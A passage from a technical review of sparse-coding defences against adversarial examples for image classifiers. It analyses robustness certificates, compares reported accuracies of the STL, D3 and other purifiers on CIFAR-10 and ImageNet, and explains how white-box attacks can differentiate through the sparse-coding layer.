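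The results for networks also depended heavily on the attack. In *Combating Adversarial Attacks Using Sparse Representations*, a small convolutional network on all ten digits kept 84.04% accuracy under the strongest attack tried, with ε = 0.25. In *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends*, Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues (2018) later ran PGD from 100 random starting points, and accuracy fell to 61.04% even with a smaller ε of 0.2. The two tests used different wavelets and slightly different values of K, but the stronger attack is the most likely reason for the drop. The front end still made a large difference, since accuracy under the same PGD attack was only 5.12% without it.

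Three PGD attacks differed in how they computed gradients through the front end. The first treated the front end as if it returned its input unchanged, and left 64.62% accuracy. The second used the front end's local derivative, which is the projector onto the retained wavelets, and left 65.48%. The third repeatedly updated its estimate of which wavelets the front end would retain, and left 61.04%. Using the local derivative was therefore no more effective than ignoring the front end in the gradient, probably because a perturbation of this size changes which wavelets are retained.

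The Carlini-Wagner ℓ2 attack, which has no fixed ℓ∞ limit, reduced accuracy to 0.92%, but 94% of its images exceeded the ℓ∞ budget of 0.2. The front end made adversarial examples within the budget harder to find but did not eliminate them.

### Layered sparse coding

Romano, Aberdam and colleagues (2018) studied convolutional sparse codes directly in *Adversarial Noise Attacks of Deep Learning Architectures*. They assumed that each clean signal is an exact combination of a few atoms from a known dictionary, and that a linear classifier applied to the signal's true code gives the right label. They measured sparsity locally, using k, the largest number of non-zero coefficients in any stripe. A stripe is the group of coefficients whose atoms overlap a given patch.

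For two classes, suppose that the attacker's perturbation has ℓ2 length at most ε, and that the defender finds the locally sparsest code whose reconstruction is within ε of the attacked signal. The label survives if

ε < M√(1 − δ) / (2‖w‖₂),

where M is the smallest score margin of any clean signal and w is the list of classifier weights. The number δ measures how far the dictionary can distort the length of a code with up to 2k non-zero coefficients in a stripe. It is zero if the dictionary preserves length, as an orthonormal one does. The reasoning is short. Both the true code and the recovered code rebuild signals within ε of the attacked one, so their reconstructions are at most 2ε apart. The codes are then at most 2ε/√(1 − δ) apart, and this is too small a difference to change the sign of the score. The recovered code need not use exactly the right atoms.

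It is hard to compute δ, so Romano and colleagues also give a condition in terms of mutual coherence, the largest absolute inner product μ between two different atoms of length 1. Even for a vanishingly small perturbation, k has to be below

½(1 + 1/μ).

This is demanding for image filters. A flat 8×8 filter and its copy one pixel away have an inner product of 7/8, which limits k to 1. With 64 filters of this size, each patch away from the image's edges depends on 14,400 coefficients, of which only one could be non-zero. Less uniform filters are less similar to their shifted copies, but even a coherence of 0.5 limits k to 1.

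They then stack such codes, treating each layer's code as the signal that the next layer encodes. In what they call layered thresholding, each layer takes inner products with its atoms and thresholds the results, which makes the system an ordinary convolutional network. Layered basis pursuit instead solves the full sparse-coding problem at each layer.

The guarantee for layered thresholding depends on the contrast between a code's smallest and largest non-zero coefficients, because thresholding can lose a weak coefficient next to a strong one. The guarantee for layered basis pursuit does not depend on this contrast and allows up to ⅓(1 + 1/μ) non-zero coefficients per stripe. Whether this limit is less strict than the one for thresholding, as Romano and colleagues describe it, depends on the contrast. With μ = 0.1 and hardly any noise, basis pursuit allows three non-zero coefficients per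 stripe, while thresholding allows one if the smallest coefficient is a fifth of the largest and five if they are all equal.

A clearer advantage of basis pursuit is that its error bound shrinks to zero with the perturbation. The bound for thresholding does not, because thresholding distorts the code even without an attack. However, the bound for basis pursuit grows by a factor of at least 7.5 per layer, or about 420 over three layers, so the guarantee for a deep network covers only tiny perturbations.

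Romano and colleagues report that layered basis pursuit also resisted FGSM better on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They acknowledge that their assumptions do not hold for these datasets, because nobody knows the true dictionaries of real images.

### A certificate for each image

Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, do not assume a true dictionary. They prove a certificate, a guarantee that no perturbation up to a certain length can change the label of a particular image. The classifier is again linear in the sparse code, and the defender can compute everything in the certificate.

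The certificate starts from the encoder gap. For every atom dᵢ of length 1, compute

λ − |dᵢᵀ(x − Dα)|.

This is zero for an atom in use and between 0 and λ for the others. A larger value means the atom is further from entering the code. The encoder gap τ is the (s+1)-th smallest of these values, so it is zero unless s is at least the number of atoms in use.

Three more numbers are needed. The margin ρ is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. The number c is the largest ℓ2 distance between the weights of two labels. The overlap μ is now the largest total of absolute inner products between one atom and any s − 1 others, known as the Babel function, which is at least as large as the mutual coherence when s is 2 or more. The label cannot change if the perturbation's ℓ2 length is at most

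min{ τ/2, ρ√(1 − μ)/c }.

The τ/2 term ensures that only the s atoms set aside can enter the code. The code then moves by at most 1/√(1 − μ) times the length of the perturbation, and the difference between two scores changes by at most c times that distance. The other term ensures that this change is too small to overcome the margin.

For example, let τ = 0.12, ρ = 0.5, μ = 0.36 and c = 2. The two terms are 0.12/2 = 0.06 and 0.5 × 0.8/2 = 0.2, and the certified radius is the smaller one, 0.06. A more confident classifier would not increase it, because the encoder gap sets the limit.

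Since τ cannot exceed λ, the radius cannot exceed λ/2, however large the margin. A larger λ raises this limit but makes the code cruder, which can lower accuracy. A larger s widens the gap but increases the overlap, so Sulam and colleagues use the value of s that gives the largest radius. The factor of ½ in τ/2 appears to be avoidable. The leftover is continuous and its derivative is an orthogonal projector too, so a perturbation changes the leftover by at most the perturbation's length. A gap of τ should therefore protect against perturbations shorter than τ, which would double the radius in the example to 0.12.

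Sulam and colleagues tested the certificate on artificial data with a dictionary whose atoms barely overlap (a mutual coherence of 0.054). PGD changed no labels within the certified radius, as the theorem requires. On 200 MNIST digits, they report certified accuracy, the share of images that are both classified correctly and certified at a given radius. The dictionary had 256 atoms and was trained together with the classifier, with a penalty on overlap between atoms. With λ at 0.2 and 0.3, the certified radius could be at most 0.1 and 0.15, respectively.

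The certified accuracy was comparable to that of randomized smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input and certifies the most common label. Smoothing has to run the classifier many times, and its guarantee has a small probability of failing (0.01% in this test). The sparse-coding certificate is deterministic and takes little computation. Encoder gaps were also measured on CIFAR-10 images, but certified accuracy was reported only for MNIST.

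Sulam and colleagues prove a second result about how well robustness on training images carries over to new ones. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the leading term in the difference between the average losses under attack is

b√((d + 1)p/m),

where b is the largest possible loss, d the number of pixels, p the number of atoms and m the number of training images. With 784 pixels, 256 atoms and all 60,000 MNIST training images, this is about 1.8b. The difference can never exceed b, so the bound has no force at that size. It is more useful as an account of what helps, namely more data, a smaller dictionary and a wide encoder gap.

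### Sparse principal components

Steunou and colleagues study a simpler kind of sparsity, sparse principal component analysis (PCA). PCA describes an image by its position along the directions in which a collection of images varies most. In sparse PCA, each direction uses only a few pixels. Sparse PCA uses the same directions for every image, so an attacker cannot change which ones are used, but the description of an image need not be sparse.

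Let W be the matrix whose rows are the directions. For a linear classifier with weights u applied to Wx, Steunou and colleagues prove that the smallest perturbation needed to reach the decision boundary is

margin / ‖Wᵀu‖₁ in ℓ∞, and margin / ‖Wᵀu‖₂ in ℓ2.

Because the whole system is linear, the boundary is flat and these radii are the exact distances from the image to it. They hold for any W, sparse or not.

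Steunou and colleagues argue that sparsity increases both radii by shrinking the norms of W. The argument is plausible for ℓ∞. Each direction has ℓ2 length 1, and if it is spread over all 784 pixels of a digit, its ℓ1 length can be as high as 28. If it uses only 5% of the pixels, as in their experiments, its ℓ1 length is at most about 6.3. Slight changes to every pixel can then add up to much less along that direction.

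The argument does not work for ℓ2. PCA directions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so the ℓ2 operator norm of W, the largest factor by which it can lengthen a perturbation, is 1. Sparse directions also have length 1, so setting some entries to zero makes the others larger. They need not be at right angles, so the norm is at least 1. Sparsity therefore cannot improve the general ℓ2 bound, although it might increase the radius for particular weights or lead to a larger margin.

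Steunou and colleagues tested a small non-linear network placed after the projection. They measured its accuracy under attack but did not compute certified accuracy, so the experiments do not test the exact certificates. On MNIST, an FGSM attack with ε = 0.1 left accuracy above 95% with sparse PCA and below 80% with ordinary PCA. At ε = 0.2, accuracy was about 70% with sparse PCA and near chance with ordinary PCA. Sparse PCA also did better on greyscale CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and frogs. Under ℓ2 attacks on MNIST, the two did about equally well for small perturbations, and sparse PCA did better as the perturbations grew.

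These results support sparse PCA on easy tasks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reject PCA for ImageNet because it usually removes fine detail that a classifier needs to distinguish 1,000 classes. A dictionary can represent more because it uses different atoms for different images, but robustness is harder to prove when the support changes.

### Why none of this covers the STL on ImageNet

The exact results are for linear classifiers, while the STL passes its reconstructed image to a deep network. The bound on the reconstruction still applies, but a certificate also requires a guarantee for the network. Steunou and colleagues give a general way to derive such a certificate using the network's Lipschitz constant, the most its scores can change per unit of change in its input. The available estimates of this constant are usually very loose for deep networks.

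The bound also fails if a perturbation changes which of the ten ImageNet dictionaries the STL chooses, because the output can then jump.

The overlap between atoms also rules out the certificate of Sulam and colleagues, even with a linear classifier. They note that their conditions may be prohibitive for convolutional dictionaries. The number s must be at least the number of atoms in use, presumably thousands for a detailed photograph. The overlap μ then sums the inner products of one atom with thousands of others, and it must stay below 1. For a flat 8×8 filter, the two copies shifted one pixel to either side already contribute 1.75.

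Even if the atoms did not overlap, the certified radius would be too small to cover the perturbations Sun and colleagues used. Each of the STL's colour atoms has length √3, because its three channels each have length 1. Rescaling the atoms to length 1 turns the default λ of 0.2 into about 0.115, which limits the certified radius to at most 0.058. A 224×224 colour image with a root-mean-square pixel value of 0.5 has length 194. On such an image, the smaller of Sun and colleagues' settings, a relative ℓ2 size of 0.04, is a perturbation of length 7.8, more than 130 times the largest possible certified radius.

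A certificate that limited the perturbation in each patch would be less restrictive, and Sulam and colleagues suggest a local version of the encoder gap for convolutional codes. A perturbation of the same relative size, spread evenly over the image, changes an 8×8 colour patch by about 0.28. If the ceiling of 0.058 applied to each patch, this change would still be nearly five times too large.

Randomized smoothing could in principle certify the STL and its network together, since it works with any classifier. But this would require solving the sparse-coding problem for many noisy copies of each image, and the guarantee would come from the added noise rather than from the sparse code.

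## Robustness to resolution, perturbation size and dataset under attacks that ignore the defence

No one has proved that the STL makes a deep network robust, so the claim rests on experiments. In the main experiments, Sun and colleagues computed adversarial images on a classifier without the STL and then passed them through the layer. These attacks are static because they ignore the sparse coding.

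The experiments used CIFAR-10, the full ImageNet and ImageNet-10. Sun and colleagues made ImageNet-10 by hand-picking ten broad classes from ImageNet, such as bird, car and cat. Each class had 8,000 training and 2,000 test images, at 64×64 and 128×128 pixels. The classifier was VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network, for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, and ResNet-50 for the full ImageNet. Perturbations had a relative ℓ2 size of 0.04 or 0.08 for FGSM, and 0.04 for BIM, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack (CW). One ImageNet experiment used 0.06 throughout, to match earlier papers.

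Sun and colleagues tested the STL in front of the unmodified network that the attacks had targeted, which is a grey-box test, and in front of a network retrained on rebuilt images. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, the reported undefended accuracies are identical in the two tests, so both tests probably used the same attacked images. If so, the attacker never had the retrained weights, which fits the description of these attacks as black-box.

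### Resolution

The table gives accuracy for the STL with clusters, and for VGG-16 without any defence.

| Images | Defence | Clean | FGSM, 0.04 | FGSM, 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32×32 | None | 93.0% | 65.2% | 58.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 32×32 | STL, unmodified classifier | 83.6% | 75.5% | 71.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 32×32 | STL, retrained classifier | 90.1% | 87.2% | 85.7% |
| ImageNet-10, 64×64 | None | 86.7% | 30.8% | 28.2% |
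| ImageNet-10, 64×64 | STL, unmodified classifier | 80.2% | 69.1% | 57.3% |
| ImageNet-10, 64×64 | STL, retrained classifier | 84.2% | 80.4% | 75.1% |
| ImageNet-10, 128×128 | None | 89.9% | 24.1% | 21.2% |
| ImageNet-10, 128×128 | STL, unmodified classifier | 87.6% | 66.1% | 47.3% |
| ImageNet-10, 128×128 | STL, retrained classifier | 87.2% | 83.6% | 74.2% |

Under FGSM at 0.04, the retrained classifier loses 3.0 percentage points at 32 pixels, 3.8 at 64 and 3.7 at 128, which supports the claim of robustness to resolution. Under FGSM at 0.08, the losses increase with resolution, from 4.4 to 9.1 to 13.0 points, which does not support the claim. The classifier is more accurate on clean images at 128 pixels than at 64, but its accuracy under the larger attack is nearly the same at both resolutions.

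Two older defences were more accurate than the STL at 128 pixels under the larger attack. Image quilting reached 76.1%, and the crop ensemble from Guo and colleagues, which combines random crops, total variation minimization and quilting, reached 76.4%. Both were 7.4 points below their clean accuracy. The STL was only about two points behind, but that gap is well beyond sampling error if the test used all 20,000 images. At 64 pixels the STL led with 75.1%, compared with 73.0% for quilting and 69.7% for the crop ensemble.

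Guo and colleagues found that quilting's accuracy hardly fell as perturbations grew. This makes sense because an attacker can change which clean patches quilting uses but can't put new pixel values into the picture. But quilting also loses detail, which matters more in a small image. At 64 pixels, its accuracy on clean images was 77.4% even after retraining, nearly seven points below the STL's.

With the unmodified classifier, the STL depends much more on resolution. Under FGSM at 0.08, the accuracy losses are 12.6, 22.9 and 40.3 points at 32, 64 and 128 pixels, and at 0.04 they are 8.1, 11.0 and 21.5. One possible reason is that λ is 0.2 by default at every resolution. Placing the STL in front of the unmodified network lowers clean accuracy by 9.4 points at 32 pixels, 6.5 at 64 and 2.3 at 128. An 8×8 filter covers 1/16 of a CIFAR-10 image but 1/256 of a 128-pixel image, where the same object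 takes up more pixels and most patches contain less detail. The same λ may therefore remove less of the information the classifier uses, and less of the attack. A larger λ at higher resolutions might restore the balance between clean accuracy and robustness.

The attack also becomes more effective as resolution increases. Under FGSM at 0.08, the undefended network's accuracy falls from 58% at 32 pixels to 28% at 64 and 21% at 128, probably in part because small changes to more pixel values can add up to a larger effect. The dataset also changes between 32 and 64 pixels, so only the drop from 64 to 128 shows the effect of resolution alone.

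Sun and colleagues say that other defences work only over a limited range of resolutions, but they do not test this. They compare each rival only at the resolution that suits it: MagNet and PixelDefend on CIFAR-10, and quilting and the crop ensemble on ImageNet images. They also leave D3 out of the CIFAR-10 comparison, although Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that its accuracy on that dataset was 80% under FGSM and 87% on clean images.

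### Perturbation size

Sun and colleagues also raised the relative size of the FGSM perturbation to 0.20. Under the brightness assumption used earlier, this changes each pixel value by about 26/255, roughly three times the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They compared the retrained STL with a network trained on FGSM images of relative size 0.08.

| Relative ℓ2 size of FGSM | CIFAR-10: no defence | CIFAR-10: FGSM-trained | CIFAR-10: STL | ImageNet-10, 64×64: no defence | ImageNet-10, 64×64: FGSM-trained | ImageNet-10, 64×64: STL |
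|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.0% | 91.6% | 90.1% | 86.7% | 83.6% | 84.2% |
| 0.04 | 65.2% | 90.8% | 87.2% | 30.8% | 82.6% | 80.4% |
| 0.08 | 58.2% | 88.9% | 85.7% | 28.2% | 79.8% | 75.1% |
| 0.12 | 34.1% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 24.3% | 75.2% | 70.2% |
| 0.20 | 20.0% | 77.3% | 76.3% | 18.9% | 65.8% | 64.7% |

The STL's accuracy declines gradually as the perturbation size increases. The FGSM-trained network remains more accurate under attack, but at a perturbation size of 0.20 its lead is only about one percentage point on either dataset, even though the STL was trained without FGSM images.

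Universal perturbations reverse the order, as the earlier comparison with FGSM training showed. This supports the argument for attack-agnostic design, but only for one kind of unfamiliar attack, since Sun and colleagues do not report how the FGSM-trained network handled BIM, DeepFool or CW. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found related evidence when they tested the best defence from a 2017 competition, a denoiser trained on FGSM images. On ImageNet it scored 71.9% under FGSM but 59.8% under DeepFool. D3 scored 63.1% to 64.8% under DeepFool, even though the competition entry had a more accurate classifier.

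The perturbation-size result is limited because FGSM is a weak attack. At 0.08 it leaves the undefended CIFAR-10 network at 58%, so only about 35 in every 100 images need repairing. BIM brings the same network down to 18% with a perturbation half as large. Doubling the size of the FGSM perturbation from 0.04 to 0.08 lowers undefended accuracy by just 7 points on CIFAR-10 and 3 on ImageNet-10, much less than a good attack would. FGSM gains so little because it takes one long step in a direction computed at the clean image, and the best direction changes along the way.

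Even BIM seems weak here. A relative size of 0.04 corresponds to a length of about 1.1 on CIFAR-10, whereas the PGD attacks of Shamir and colleagues needed an average length of only 0.30 to change a label. The comparison is rough because their networks distinguished only two classes, but an iterative attack allowed a length of about 1.1 should reduce an undefended network's accuracy to far below 18%. Sun and colleagues do not report how many steps their BIM attack took.

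Differences in attack strength also make results hard to compare across papers. In PixelDefend's own evaluation, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reproduce, a VGG network's accuracy under FGSM is 30% without a defence and 52% with PixelDefend. In the tests of Sun and colleagues, accuracy under FGSM at 0.08 is 68% with PixelDefend in front of an unmodified classifier and 83% with PixelDefend in front of a retrained one.

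Only the FGSM tests varied the perturbation size. BIM, DeepFool and CW were tested at 0.04 on the smaller datasets and at one further size, 0.06, on ImageNet. The claim that the STL handles large perturbations therefore depends on FGSM, a one-step attack computed without the STL.

### A larger dataset

Sun and colleagues use robustness to "dataset scale" to mean that the STL still works on a larger benchmark. They did not vary the amount of training data. Moving from ImageNet-10 to the full ImageNet raises the number of classes from 10 to 1,000 and also changes the resolution, the network and the number of clusters.

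The table shows the results for retrained classifiers on ImageNet at an average relative perturbation size of 0.06. In each D3 row, the brackets contain the number of atoms in each dictionary and the number used per patch. All the networks are ResNet-50s.

| Defence | Clean | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | CW | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 10.7% | 1.2% | 1.0% | 1.9% | 13.3% |
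| Quilting | 70.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% | 65.2% | 64.1% | – |
| Total variation minimization and quilting | 72.4% | 65.7% | 65.8% | 65.8% | 64.0% | – |
| Crop ensemble | 72.1% | 66.7% | 67.0% | 67.1% | 65.3% | – |
| Pixel deflection ensemble | 71.9% | 63.7% | 63.3% | 63.8% | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| D3 (40,000; 5) | 71.8% | 68.6% | – | 63.1% | 63.3% | 71.5% |
| D3 (10,000; 5) | 70.8% | 68.3% | – | 64.6% | 64.8% | 70.3% |
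| D3 (10,000; 4) | 69.0% | 67.1% | – | 64.8% | 65.0% | 68.9% |
| STL | 72.1% | 69.3% | 67.8% | 68.5% | 67.7% | 71.2% |

Pixel deflection swaps pixel values with others nearby, and the ensemble combines it with wavelet denoising.

Two details differ from the table that Sun and colleagues printed. They give the crop ensemble 63.5% under CW, but the original figure from Guo and colleagues is 65.31%, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues copy it correctly as 65.3%. The last two digits of 0.653 probably changed places. The correction cuts the STL's lead under CW from 3.4 to 2.4 points. Sun and colleagues also leave D3's CW column blank, although the D3 paper has those results. They cite its first version, which may have lacked them. (Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made a slip of their own in a different comparison, where they give quilting a clean accuracy of 66.9% instead of 69.66%.)

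The STL comes first under FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and CW, by margins of 0.7 to 2.4 points, and second to D3 on universal perturbations. Such narrow margins are weak evidence that one defence is better than another, especially since the figures for D3 and quilting match those in the original papers, where each group generated its own attacks. The choice of network can matter more than the choice of purifier. When Guo and colleagues put their crop ensemble in front of an Inception-v4 network instead of a ResNet-50, accuracy on the same attacked images rose by about 4 to 5 points, to between 70% and 72%. They note that Inception-v4 is also more accurate on clean images, so the gain may not come entirely from the attack's failure to transfer.

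Still, the STL works on ImageNet, unlike many earlier purifiers. Its accuracy falls by only 2.8 points under FGSM, less than on ImageNet-10 under the larger FGSM attack. The losses therefore do not simply grow with resolution, although the network and attack size also differ. With an unmodified ResNet-50, the STL's accuracy was 69.2% on clean images, 60.5% under FGSM at 0.04, 55.9% under FGSM at 0.08, and between 62% and 65% under the other attacks. Quilting in front of the same network gave only 41.7% on clean images.

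The tests of D3 are better evidence of how the number of classes affects robustness. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested it on 1,000 ImageNet classes and again on 50 chosen at random. In the grey-box setting, DeepFool lowered the accuracy of the D3 version with the largest dictionaries by 13.1 points with 1,000 classes and by 8.0 points with 50. Results on ten chosen classes are therefore likely to overstate a defence's robustness.

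### When the attacker has the retrained weights

Retraining a classifier on purified images teaches it to recognise such images, but it also changes the weights, so they no longer match those the attacker used. The black-box results combine these two effects. The comparison at 128 pixels, with FGSM at 0.08, shows how much the change in weights could matter.

| Defence, ImageNet-10 at 128×128 | Clean, unmodified classifier | Clean, retrained classifier | Attacked, unmodified classifier | Attacked, retrained classifier |
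|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9% | – | 21.2% | – |
| Total variation minimization | 85.9% | 85.7% | 25.7% | 73.0% |
| Quilting | 81.5% | 83.5% | 39.0% | 76.1% |
| Crop ensemble | 77.3% | 83.8% | 46.2% | 76.4% |
| Pixel deflection ensemble | 87.9% | 86.0% | 23.3% | 67.4% |
| STL | 87.6% | 87.2% | 47.3% | 74.2% |

The pixel deflection ensemble raises accuracy on attacked images only from 21% to 23% when placed in front of the unmodified classifier. Retraining the classifier raises it to 67%, though clean accuracy falls slightly. Most of this 44-point gain probably comes from attacking one network and testing another. Training on altered images may also make a network less sensitive to small changes, but better recognition of purified images can hardly explain so large a gain. The STL gains 27 points on attacked images, also without any gain on clean ones.

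"No defence" is the wrong baseline for the retrained classifiers, because it measures the attack on the network the attack was designed for. A fairer baseline, which Sun and colleagues do not include, would be a second ordinary network with different weights, tested on the same images.

The order of the attacks supports the same conclusion. On CIFAR-10, the undefended network's accuracy is 65% under FGSM at a perturbation size of 0.04, 18% under BIM and DeepFool, and 9% under CW. With the retrained STL, accuracy under FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and CW is 87.2%, 88.0%, 88.9% and 89.0% respectively, so the attacks that did the most damage without the defence do the least with it. A likely explanation is that iterative attacks fit the perturbation closely to one network's decision boundary, so small changes to the image or the weights make it less effective. FGSM's perturbation is cruder and is probably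 less sensitive to those changes.

Guo and colleagues found that retraining made all five of their transformations far more effective against attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50. When they attacked the retrained networks themselves, JPEG compression and reducing the number of brightness levels were weak defences. Combining cropping, total variation minimization and quilting did best against DeepFool, with 51.5% accuracy.

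Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made the same comparison for D3. In the table, the black-box attacker uses a different network's weights, and the grey-box attacker uses the retrained network's weights. Neither attacker accounts for the purifier.

| Defence | DeepFool, black-box | DeepFool, grey-box | CW, black-box | CW, grey-box | FGSM, black-box | FGSM, grey-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quilting | 65.2% | 34.5% | 64.1% | 30.5% | 65.5% | 39.6% |
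| D3 (40,000; 5) | 63.1% | 58.7% | 63.3% | 57.9% | 68.6% | 67.3% |
| D3 (10,000; 5) | 64.6% | 62.3% | 64.8% | 62.4% | 68.3% | 67.5% |
| D3 (10,000; 4) | 64.8% | 64.4% | 65.0% | 64.5% | 67.1% | 67.1% |

Quilting loses between 26 and 34 points once the attacker has the weights, even though the attacker still ignores the quilting. It looks about as good as D3 in the black-box test but far worse in the grey-box test. A black-box ranking is therefore a poor guide to how defences will compare against a better-informed attacker.

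The grey-box result for D3 is good evidence that its projection helps. Without the projection, the same attacks cut the retrained network's accuracy to 6.2% for FGSM and 9.2% for DeepFool. With it, the most robust version of D3 is almost as accurate as in the black-box test. The attacks don't target the atoms that D3 selects, so the result doesn't show how well D3 would resist an attacker who does. Athalye and colleagues later attacked the defence of Guo and colleagues by including its transformations in the attack calculation.

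This test is missing for the STL. The results on ImageNet come from the black-box setting, where quilting also does well, and the grey-box results come only from unmodified classifiers. The grey-box results suggest that the layer removes part of a perturbation computed with the correct weights. For example, the STL raises accuracy on ImageNet under DeepFool from 1% to 65%. But for the reason given earlier, more of the perturbation would probably pass through the layer if the attack used a retrained classifier's weights, and the results from the unmodified network are not enough to infer how much.

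### Image quality against robustness

To compare how well defences preserve the picture and remove the perturbation, Sun and colleagues use an interval that runs from accuracy on purified attacked images to accuracy on purified clean ones. A good defence has an interval that is both short and high. With the unmodified VGG-16 at 64 pixels and FGSM at 0.08, the intervals are:

| Defence | Attacked | Clean | Length of interval, in points |
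|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation minimization | 34.0% | 81.7% | 47.7 |
| Quilting | 45.4% | 63.2% | 17.8 |
| Crop ensemble | 45.7% | 55.9% | 10.2 |
| Pixel deflection ensemble | 33.9% | 79.5% | 45.6 |
| STL | 57.3% | 80.2% | 22.9 |

The STL strikes the best balance between clean and attacked accuracy on this test. Its accuracy on attacked images is more than 11 points higher than any rival's, and its clean accuracy is close to the best. The crop ensemble has the smallest gap between the two accuracies, less than half the STL's, but only because it damages clean images so much. A small gap is therefore not enough to call a defence robust.

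Sun and colleagues also use the peak signal-to-noise ratio to measure how close each purified attacked image is to the clean original, and the STL again does best. The scale of their plot runs from 23 to 28 decibels, which corresponds to root-mean-square differences of about 18/255 down to 10/255. FGSM at 0.08 changes pixel values by about 10/255 under the earlier brightness assumption. The purified image is therefore no closer to the original, pixel by pixel, than the attacked image was, and the defence helps because the remaining differences confuse the classifier less.

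Increasing λ shortens the STL's interval, while adding filters lengthens it. The sizes of the two effects aren't comparable because the λ experiment used the unmodified classifier and the filter experiment used retrained classifiers.

D3's main control is κ, the number of atoms per patch. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that clean accuracy rises steadily with κ. Accuracy under attack rises at first, because very few atoms leave too little detail to recognise the image, and then falls. For DeepFool, the best compromise was κ = 4. They chose the settings for their main tests after seeing such curves, so they used adversarial examples to tune D3, though not to train it.

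The best setting also depends on the attack. Going from 40,000 atoms and κ = 5 to 10,000 atoms and κ = 4 lowers D3's clean accuracy by 2.8 points. In the grey-box test, the same change raises accuracy by 5.7 points under DeepFool and 6.6 under CW, but lowers it by 0.2 under FGSM and 2.8 under universal perturbations. Someone who tuned D3 on FGSM or universal perturbations alone would therefore pick the 40,000-atom version, which is more vulnerable to DeepFool and CW. Sun and colleagues studied λ only with FGSM at 0.08, so a value above their default of 0.2 might have worked better against a stronger attack.

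## White-box attacks computed through the projection

None of these attackers tried to account for the STL. A white-box attacker looks for a perturbation that still fools the classifier after passing through the layer, usually by following the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the original input. The layer sits between the input and the classifier, so the attacker also needs a derivative for the sparse-coding step, or a usable substitute.

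### Getting a gradient through a sparse code

Let g be the gradient of the loss at the rebuilt image T(x), which the attacker gets from the classifier as usual. The derivative of T is P_S, the orthogonal projector onto the span of the active atoms, so by the chain rule the exact gradient at the input is P_S g. The attacker computes it by finding the combination of active atoms closest to g, an ordinary least-squares problem. This requires only the dictionary and the support, so it doesn't matter which algorithm the defender used to solve the coding problem.

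The simplest form of BPDA treats the layer as the identity and uses g itself. For the STL this works better than one might expect. A small step along g changes the loss in proportion to

gᵀP_S g = ‖P_S g‖₂²,

which is never negative, so the step wastes some of the perturbation but does not point the wrong way. The guarantee applies only to ℓ2 steps. An ℓ∞ attack moves every pixel value by the same amount according to the sign of g, and after projection such a step can lower the loss.

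For larger steps, the identity can raise the loss more than the exact derivative does. The earlier example has four orthonormal atoms, λ = 0.2 and a clean signal with coefficients (3.0, 1.2, 0.1, −0.05). If the loss is linear nearby with g = (0.3, 0.4, 1.2, 0), the exact gradient is (0.3, 0.4, 0, 0), because only the first two atoms are in use. The table shows how much the loss rises after a single step in each direction.

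| Length of step | Rise in loss, identity | Rise in loss, exact derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.065 | 0.013 | 0.033 |
| 0.13 | 0.049 | 0.065 |
| 0.26 | 0.218 | 0.130 |

The classifier is most sensitive to the third atom. The exact derivative for that atom is zero because a tiny change in its coefficient has no effect on the output. An attack that uses the identity in place of the exact derivative keeps changing the coefficient until it crosses the threshold. Tests of the wavelet front end gave a similar result.

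A third method is to unroll the solver, which means treating each iteration as a layer of a neural network and sending gradients back through all of them. In a simple solver, each iteration computes

αₖ = soft-threshold( αₖ₋₁ + (1/L) Dᵀ(x − Dαₖ₋₁), λ/L ),

where L is a constant that limits the step size. If Jₖ is the derivative of αₖ with respect to the input, then

Jₖ = Mₖ [ (I − DᵀD/L) Jₖ₋₁ + Dᵀ/L ],

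where Mₖ sets the rows of all zero coefficients to zero. With orthonormal atoms and L = 2, the derivative of the reconstruction along an active atom is 0.5 after one iteration, 0.75 after two and 0.875 after three. It approaches 1, which is the exact value.

Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Adaptive Convolutional Sparse Coding via Information Bottleneck for Robust Visual Representation*, write out a very similar recursion for FISTA, a faster solver. They differentiate with respect to λ to learn it during training, but an attacker can differentiate with respect to the image in the same way. Differentiating through a convolutional sparse code is now routine, at least when the solver runs for only a couple of iterations. Replacing the first layer of a ResNet-18 with two FISTA iterations slowed training on CIFAR-10 only from 1,600 to 1,324 images per second.

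Memory becomes a problem with many iterations, because the attacker has to store a set of feature maps for each one. A set of 64 maps for a 224×224 image has 3.2 million entries, or about 13 megabytes. Athalye and colleagues also warn that gradients can explode or vanish in long optimization loops. In the simple solver above, gradients can't grow exponentially, because multiplying by I − DᵀD/L never increases a vector's norm.

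| Method | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Identity | The output does not resemble the input, or an ℓ∞ step loses its direction after projection |
| Smooth stand-in for one non-differentiable step | The stand-in is too steep, so most gradients vanish, or too flat to resemble the real step |
| Unrolled solver | Memory runs out, or the attacker unrolls too few iterations and attacks a different function |
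| Exact local derivative | It misses atoms just below the threshold, and it is zero if small changes never affect the output |

The sign step in Bakiskan and colleagues' front end has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, because a small change to a coefficient usually leaves its sign the same. The exact derivative is therefore useless for computing an attack. The STL's derivative is instead a projector, which passes on part of the gradient.

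### Whether the STL hides its gradient

Sun and colleagues give gradient obfuscation as one reason the STL resists gradient-based attacks. They describe the layer as non-differentiable and its optimization problem as non-convex.

Neither description is right if the filters are fixed. The coding problem is then convex, and the reconstructed image is unique even if several codes produce it. As shown earlier, the STL with a single dictionary never moves two images further apart, so by Rademacher's theorem it has a derivative at almost every point. The exceptions are inputs where an atom is just entering or leaving the code. At these inputs, an attacker can use the derivative from either side.

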